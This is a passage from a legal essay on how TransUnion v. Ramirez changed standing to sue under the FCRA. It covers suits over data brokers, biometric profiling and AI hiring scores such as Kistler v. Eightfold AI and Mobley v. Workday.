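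Thomas thought "format" poorly described what had happened. TransUnion had sent people credit files without the alert and never told them in its letter that the alert was on their reports. Someone who read both documents carefully could still have missed the problem, and the jury had found that the company willfully failed to disclose it.

In a footnote, Kavanaugh rejected the plaintiffs' argument that TransUnion had disseminated the files to its own employees and to the firms that printed its letters. He wrote that they had raised it too late and that it failed anyway, because defamation generally requires proof that the document was read and "not merely processed." Thomas replied with older cases in which courts had found publication when the only outsider was a telegraph company or a stenographer.

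The remark could matter a great deal for automated profiling, where often no human reads a file. A company might argue that a score passed from one computer to another has never reached a reader. However, Kavanaugh was writing about printing companies, which had no reason to act on what they printed. If a lender's software reads the score and refuses a loan, the applicant can point to the lost loan and does not need the comparison with defamation. The remark is a greater risk to people who have been scored by software but cannot identify any consequence.

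### What remains of the 2017 test

After *TransUnion*, a plaintiff can no longer rely merely on Congress having written a provision to protect a concrete interest. The Second Circuit, which had devised the two questions, reached this conclusion within five months in *Maddox v. Bank of N.Y. Mellon Trust Co., N.A.* (2021). Two sisters had paid off a mortgage, and the bank took nearly a year to record the payoff, though New York law allowed it thirty days. The court at first let them sue for the $1,500 penalty, but then withdrew that opinion and held that the type of harm a statute guards against is "of little (or no) import". The sisters had to show that they themselves were harmed. The false impression that they still owed money "may have been public and available to all", but they had not alleged any damage to their reputations.

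The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform welcomed the change. It argued that decisions based on harm to generalized statutory "interests" had in practice revived the rule, rejected in *Spokeo*, that a statutory violation is enough for standing (Institute for Legal Reform, 2022). That criticism is fair to courts that stopped after the first question, but less fair to O'Scannlain, who went on to examine what Spokeo had published about Robins.

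The phrase "material risk of harm" has also lost most, but not all, of its force in suits for damages. In *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan Companies*, a data breach case, the Second Circuit held that a heightened risk of identity theft could still be a concrete injury, according to Public Citizen's *Second Circuit Addresses Impact of Transunion on Risk-Based Standing Precedent*.

O'Scannlain's reliance on publication has held up better. He found that Robins was injured when Spokeo published the profile, so his ruling does not depend on the kind of risk that Kavanaugh rejected. He left open whether an unpublished report can injure anyone, and the Supreme Court has since held that it generally cannot in a suit for damages.

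Robins's profile still fits the comparison with defamation, though less neatly than a terrorist alert does. Spokeo put false statements about him where strangers could read them, and someone had searched for his name. But Kavanaugh described defamation as a statement that exposes a person to "hatred, contempt, or ridicule", and a false claim that someone has a graduate degree does not do that. Much depends on which test a court applies. Some appeals courts compare the plaintiff's injury with each element of the older claim, while others ask only whether the harm is similar in kind. The Ninth Circuit noted this split in *Popa v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) but did not resolve it. Robins would do better under the looser test, since a profile that misleads employers about a job seeker does the same sort of harm as a slur on his professional fitness.

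Robins's allegations were enough in 2017 because the case had not gone beyond the complaint, but the *TransUnion* plaintiffs had been through a trial. At that stage, Robins would also have had to prove that someone else had seen his profile, and the members of his class would have had to prove the same about theirs.

### Who decides what counts as harm

Kavanaugh defended the concrete-harm requirement as part of the separation of powers. Suppose, he wrote, that a factory in Maine illegally pollutes a neighbor's land. The neighbor can sue, but a person in Hawaii cannot, even if Congress offers them both a cash award. The person in Hawaii wants only to make the factory obey the law, and that is a job for the executive branch, whose officials, unlike private plaintiffs and their lawyers, answer to voters.

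The example is persuasive about Hawaii but has little bearing on the 6,332 class members, whose own files connected them by name with terrorism. Thomas, whose theory of private rights would have let all of them sue, argued that history contradicted the majority. The first Congress let copyright holders collect statutory damages without proving financial loss, and in an 1813 patent case Justice Joseph Story wrote that "every violation of a right imports some damage". The Supreme Court did not use the term "injury in fact" until 1970. Kavanaugh responded that Congress rarely let unharmed people sue before the twentieth century, so earlier judges had little reason to discuss the requirement. His response may explain why the term appeared so late, but it doesn't account for the first Congress's copyright law.

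Justice Kagan accepted that an injury must be concrete, but she accused the majority of turning a doctrine of judicial modesty into "a tool of judicial aggrandizement". She wrote that the Court had, for the first time, held that Article III barred a specific class of plaintiffs whom Congress had allowed to sue. She also asked why it was speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one. TransUnion had sold reports on nearly a quarter of the class in seven months, and Thomas asked what percentage would have been enough. Their argument is strong as common sense, but it does not fully answer Kavanaugh's objection that damages are for harm that has happened, and the plaintiffs could have tried to prove more such harm.

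Legal scholars sided with the dissenters. Chemerinsky (2021), in *What's Standing After TransUnion*, contrasted the decision with *Warth v. Seldin*, in which the Supreme Court wrote in 1975 that Congress can create rights whose violation gives standing even to someone with no other recognizable injury. Solove and Citron (2021), in *Standing and Privacy Harms*, criticized the historical comparison itself, calling it a "horseshoe test" in which a close match is enough but nobody knows how close it must be. The common law also keeps changing. Kavanaugh listed intrusion upon seclusion, a form of invasion of privacy, among the traditional harms, but it grew out of an 1890 law review article and gained wide recognition only in the twentieth century. The tort doesn't require dissemination, so Solove and Citron asked why a claim under the FCRA should.

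The majority would probably answer that a false alert is more like defamation than spying. But that comparison decided the case for 6,332 people, and the opinion contains little guidance on how to choose a comparison.

Solove and Citron also described a harm that the desk drawer comparison leaves out. People who know that their credit file contains a serious error may not apply for a loan or a job until it is fixed, and by then the job may be gone. Because they never applied, no report goes out. This is a real gap in the majority's reasoning, although recognizing this harm would have helped only class members who could show that they had read TransUnion's letter and changed their plans. In a longer article, *Privacy Harms* (2021), Citron and Solove argue that courts should often not require harm at all, because many privacy suits exist to enforce the law and the remedy should fit that purpose.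 Kavanaugh's view of the executive's role rules out suits without harm in federal court.

Their strongest argument is about the bargain behind the FCRA. Congress restricted people's state-law claims for defamation and invasion of privacy, and in exchange gave them the right to sue under the statute. In many cases, they can now bring those state-law claims against a reporting agency only if it acted with malice or willful intent to injure. The majority left that restriction in place but cut back the right to sue that Congress had given in return.

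## Lawsuits against data brokers and automated profiling systems

The *TransUnion* class sued mainly over false alerts. In many other suits over automated profiling, the plaintiffs complain that a company built a profile of them without permission or hid it from them. Neither complaint depends on an error, so the comparison with defamation is of little use, and the plaintiffs need to identify some other injury.

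### Profiles built without consent

One alternative is intrusion upon seclusion, the tort of prying into someone's private affairs. In *Patel v. Facebook* (2019), the Ninth Circuit relied on this kind of harm in a case about face recognition. Facebook's software measured faces in users' photographs and stored a template of each face to suggest names for people in new pictures. Users in Illinois sued under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires a company to get written consent before collecting such data. The court applied the two questions it had used for Robins and held that making a face template without consent invades a person's private affairs and concrete interests. The users did not have to show that Facebook had given the templates to anyone else.

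A year later, in *In re Facebook, Inc. Internet Tracking Litigation*, the same court let users sue over browsing records Facebook had collected after they logged out. Facebook's buttons on other websites sent it a record of the pages each person visited, and the company allegedly combined these records into detailed profiles that helped it sell advertising. The court counted the users' loss of control over this information as a harm. It also accepted a financial injury, because California law lets people claim profits a company earned unjustly from their data, even if they lost no money. In 2023 a federal judge in San Francisco allowed a similar suit against Oracle, which had acted as a data broker and allegedly kept dossiers on people who had never dealt with it. Oracle settled for $115 million.

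Ashley Popa visited a pet supply store's website, which used a Microsoft program to record visitors' clicks and mouse movements so that the store could replay them. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that she lacked standing because she had not identified anything embarrassing or private that the program had recorded. It compared the software to a clerk who watches shoppers to learn which aisles are popular. The court rejected Popa's argument that a violation of Pennsylvania's wiretapping law was enough by itself, because *TransUnion* had ruled that out.

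The three rulings are compatible if the injury depends on how much the data reveal. A face template can identify someone in any photograph, and months of browsing may reveal an illness or a religion. One visit to a pet store reveals very little. A federal judge applied a similar standard when dismissing a suit by California drivers over Meta's tracking software. According to Law360's *Meta Beats Calif. Drivers' DMV Data Collection Suit*, the lead plaintiffs had not shown that Meta obtained any personal or embarrassing information.

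The two Facebook rulings came before *TransUnion*, and the tracking decision relied partly on a "material risk of harm", which now counts for much less in a suit for damages. Their results probably survive, though this is an inference from Kavanaugh's listing of intrusion upon seclusion among the traditional harms. *Popa* also creates a difficulty for plaintiffs who object to what software inferred about them, because innocuous data can support revealing conclusions. These plaintiffs would benefit from alleging both what the company collected and what it concluded about them.

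### A file with its sources left out

In *Kelly v. RealPage* (2022), two people had their rental applications rejected after RealPage, a tenant-screening company, produced inaccurate reports about them. When they asked for their files, RealPage allegedly left out the private vendors that had supplied its records. The FCRA entitles people to everything in their file and to the sources of the information.

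The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, found an informational injury. It required the plaintiffs to show that RealPage had denied them information the law entitled them to, and that the denial had some adverse effect related to the statute's purpose. They met the second requirement because it is hard to correct an error without knowing where it came from. The court distinguished *TransUnion*, where class members had received the information in the wrong form, because RealPage had allegedly never disclosed its vendors.

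Under *Kelly*, plaintiffs can therefore sue over secrecy if they can identify something it prevented them from doing.

### The hidden score in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*

On January 20, 2026, job applicants Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik filed a class action against Eightfold AI in a California state court in Contra Costa County. The suit tests how far claims over automated profiling apply to AI hiring tools. Eightfold's customers include Microsoft and PayPal.

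Kistler and Bhaumik allege in *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* that when a person applies for a job on an employer's website, Eightfold's software combines the application with information from the employer and from third-party online sources. It then infers the person's skills and characteristics and scores their "likelihood of success" from 0 to 5. According to the complaint, recruiters typically look only at applicants who rank highly, and employers often discard the rest before a human reads their applications. Applicants cannot see the resulting report or dispute it. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) adds that the software allegedly labels people, for instance as a "team player" or an "introvert".

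Eightfold denies the central claims. It told reporters that it does not "scrape social media and the like" (quoted in Fisher Phillips, *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations*). It then removed the case to federal court in San Francisco. There it called the complaint "a distorted account" of its platform and the law, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI removes privacy case to federal court* (2026). In April it asked the court to dismiss the suit, and on July 9 MLex reported its final brief supporting dismissal. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, still described the case as undecided on October 1.

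The court may have to decide both whether the FCRA covers Eightfold's scores and whether hiding them caused a concrete injury. The applicants could win on one question and still lose the case in federal court because of the other.

### Is the score a consumer report?

Employers use the scores to choose whom to hire, so the purpose required by the FCRA is easy to show. The parties dispute whether Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency. In its motion to dismiss, the company says it is not, because it makes software that employers build into their own systems for internal use (MLex, *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case*, 2026). Its July brief adds that it neither compiles dossiers from third-party sources nor sells reports (MLex, *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case*, 2026).

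The TechTarget opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* defends this position by pointing out that a company doesn't become a reporting agency by selling database software in which customers store personal data. But Kistler and Bhaumik allege that Eightfold also adds outside data and evaluates it. They quote the company's marketing, which lists LinkedIn and GitHub among the public sources its platform analyzes.

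The marketing does not settle whether Eightfold assembles reports about individuals, because it does not specify how the company uses the public data. Eightfold might look up each applicant and add what it finds to that person's profile, much as a background-check firm does. Or it might use millions of public profiles to teach its software which careers tend to succeed, and then score only the information that the applicant and employer supplied. A score produced the second way is much harder to call a report assembled about an individual.

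In a 2024 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said that either practice could make a vendor a consumer reporting agency. Kistler and Bhaumik cite the circular, but the Bureau had rescinded it in May 2025, according to FindLaw. The judge must therefore rely on the text of a 1970 statute. If the applicants win on this point, vendors would need procedures to ensure accuracy and handle disputes, and employers might have to warn applicants before using a score, as the law firm ZwillGen explains.

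### Did the secrecy injure anyone?

Even if the FCRA applies, *TransUnion* requires the missing disclosures to have had an adverse effect. The applicants' best argument, following *Kelly*, is that they could not correct a report they did not know about while employers were deciding whether to hire them. Bhaumik says an employer turned her down. The argument would be stronger still if the applicants could identify an error they would have corrected.

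Concrete injury is much easier to show when the plaintiff has been rejected for something, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in federal court in San Francisco in 2023. Derek Mobley says that Workday's screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. Losing a chance at a job is an ordinary concrete injury, so the main disputes have been about whether Workday is responsible and which laws apply.

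In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case against Workday proceed, ruling that screening vendors may be liable for discrimination (Karasik, Maatman and Schaller, *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*, 2024). In June 2026 she allowed most of the newer claims as well. One of them alleges that the software uses gaps in employment as a sign of disability (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Workday says the claims are false and that its tools do not make hiring decisions.

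Kistler and Bhaumik could also emphasize that they were rejected for jobs, but that would make their class action harder to manage. Eightfold allegedly gave no applicant the required disclosures, so the whole class could prove that violation with the same evidence. Whether a score kept someone from getting a job, however, depends on the employer, the vacancy and the other candidates. Every class member needs standing, but the disclosure claim, which is the easiest to prove for the whole class, is also the most likely to lack a concrete injury.

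### Why plaintiffs choose state court

Article III limits only the federal courts, and people can also bring FCRA claims in state courts. A company can usually remove such a case to federal court, but it must then show that the court has jurisdiction, including that the plaintiff has standing. If it fails, the federal judge normally has to send the case back to state court instead of dismissing it. The company can therefore end up arguing that the plaintiff suffered a concrete injury while the plaintiff denies it.

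*Thornley v. Clearview AI* (2021) concerned a company that had copied billions of photographs from websites and sold access to a face-search system built on them. The plaintiffs sued in an Illinois court under the same biometric privacy law as in *Patel*, but they relied on a provision that forbids companies to profit from biometric data. They limited their class to people who had suffered no injury beyond the violation itself. Clearview moved the case to federal court, but the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, ruled that it belonged in state court. The court recognized that the plaintiffs had written their complaint to avoid federal court, and held that plaintiffs are generally free to do so. They could still sue in state court because the Illinois Supreme Court had ruled in 2019 that the law requires no further injury.

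A company that removes a case to federal court and later argues that nobody was hurt therefore risks being sent back to state court without a federal ruling on its other defenses. In *Yeh v. Twitter, Inc.* (2023), for example, the US District Court for the Northern District of California sent a removed case back and declared Twitter's request for dismissal moot.

Some state courts also require an injury, which makes them a less attractive alternative to federal court. In *Limon v. Circle K Stores* (2022), a job applicant who had first sued in federal court alleged that a background-check form contained extra text that the FCRA forbids. The California Court of Appeal held that he needed a concrete injury in state court as well, reasoning that even statutory damages must compensate for some harm. The California Supreme Court declined to review the decision in January 2023 (Law360, 2023).

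Consumers sued Experian, another large credit reporting agency, for omitting a notice about their rights under state law. After the case returned to state court from federal court, Experian argued that the consumers had no concrete injury, and the California Court of Appeal agreed in *Muha v. Experian* (2024). According to Public Justice, a legal advocacy group, the consumers had shown no "downstream consequences". Where courts follow *Limon*, a person not harmed by a willful violation may be unable to sue under the FCRA in any court.

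On June 4, 2026, in *Askins v. CRST Expedited, Inc.*, another division of the California Court of Appeal rejected *Limon*. The plaintiff had applied to a trucking company and received long, confusing forms about background checks. The judges noted that § 1681n provides for either "actual damages sustained by the consumer" or "damages" of $100 to $1,000, without those limiting words. *Limon* had relied on a 2019 legal dictionary, but Congress wrote the provision in 1996, when the same dictionary's definition of damages included awards for violations that caused no real loss. The *Askins* reading of the text is the better one, and federal appeals courts largely share it, requiring an injury only because of Article III.

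California's trial courts now have conflicting precedents. Defense lawyers discussed what the conflict means for decisions about removal in a July podcast, Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *The California Split* (2026). The Illinois Supreme Court took the stricter approach in *Fausett v. Walgreen* (2025). A customer's receipts had shown more digits of her card number than the FCRA allows, but she could not point to any resulting harm. The court distinguished the FCRA from state laws that expressly say who may sue, so the biometric privacy cases remain possible in Illinois.

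If the federal judge finds that Kistler and Bhaumik have no concrete injury, their suit would probably return to Contra Costa County. Trial judges there may choose between the conflicting decisions, but any appeal would go to the court that decided *Askins*. Eightfold therefore has good reason to contest whether the FCRA covers it rather than whether anyone was hurt. This is an inference from the precedents, since the company has not explained its strategy.

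Kistler and Bhaumik also sued under California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act. Two 2026 appeals rulings held that people can sue under that law without showing actual harm, as Mondaq's *New Court of Appeal Rulings Find Actual Damages Not Required* (2026) explains. An individual can recover $10,000 for a violation, but that sum is not available in class actions.

### When the government sues instead

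Government agencies do not face the concrete-injury problem because they are responsible for enforcing the law and need not show that a violation harmed any particular consumer. In 2012, for example, Spokeo agreed to pay $800,000 to settle a case that the FTC described as its first about selling internet and social media data for employment screening. The agency also accused Spokeo of posting endorsements of its own service that appeared to come from independent customers.

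The sum was small for a company with profiles of millions of people. As *Askins* notes, the FCRA sets civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each knowing violation. At that rate:

- $800,000 ÷ $2,500 = 320 violations

The parties did not calculate the settlement this way, but the figure gives a sense of its scale.

The settlement left open whether the FCRA covers people-search sites. In December 2024 the CFPB proposed a rule that would have resolved much of that question. Under the rule, data brokers that sold information about people's income, credit history or debt payments would generally have counted as consumer reporting agencies, regardless of how their customers used it. The Bureau withdrew the proposal in May 2025, the same month it rescinded the circular on hiring scores.

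State agencies have acted against some brokers. In February 2025 California's privacy agency announced a settlement with Background Alert, a people-search company that drew inferences from public records and had failed to register as a data broker. The company agreed to shut down until 2028 or pay a $50,000 fine. But public enforcement depends on an agency's budget and priorities, and penalties usually go to the government instead of the people whose data was used.

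### One applicant score in four versions

Suppose hiring software scores an applicant 2 out of 5 because it mixed up her work history with someone else's. Her correct score is 4, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 3. Suppose also that the FCRA covers the software vendor, that the vendor willfully violated the FCRA, and that the applicant sues for damages in federal court.

If a vendor sends an employer a false score and a job applicant loses an interview as a result, she has a concrete injury. If she cannot prove that the score made a difference, she must rely on the comparison with defamation. Under *TransUnion*, sending out a false terrorist alert is enough, but a low score is less insulting, and the vendor might argue that it is an opinion. She would have a stronger claim over the false work history behind the score, which is a statement of fact about her professional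 fitness, though it is uncertain whether a court would accept this.

If a vendor stores a person's score but never sends it to anyone, *TransUnion* bars that person from recovering damages in federal court for the risk that the vendor might send it. A state court claim may also fail, because the FCRA defines a consumer report as a communication, and a score that nobody has received may not violate the statute's accuracy rule.

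In the third version, she deserves her score of 2, the employer rejects her, and nobody tells her that the score exists. Under settled law, she can sue only if the secrecy had some adverse effect on her, but appeals courts have disagreed about whether losing the chance to respond is enough. In *Robertson v. Allied Solutions* (2018), the Seventh Circuit let a woman sue because an employer had withdrawn a job offer without first showing her the background report, even though she did not claim that it was wrong. The same year, in *Dutta v. State Farm*, the Ninth Circuit ruled against an applicant because accurate information in his report would have disqualified him anyway. In California, she would probably lose if the employer never makes exceptions to its minimum score, since no explanation could have changed the result.

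Finally, suppose the false score goes straight to the employer's software, which automatically rejects her, and a correct score would have earned her an interview. Losing the interview is probably a concrete injury, whether a person or a program turned her down. The Supreme Court has not ruled on such a case, so this is an inference from ordinary standing rules. As with the wrong zip code, her practical problem would be finding evidence, and she may not even know that software rejected her.
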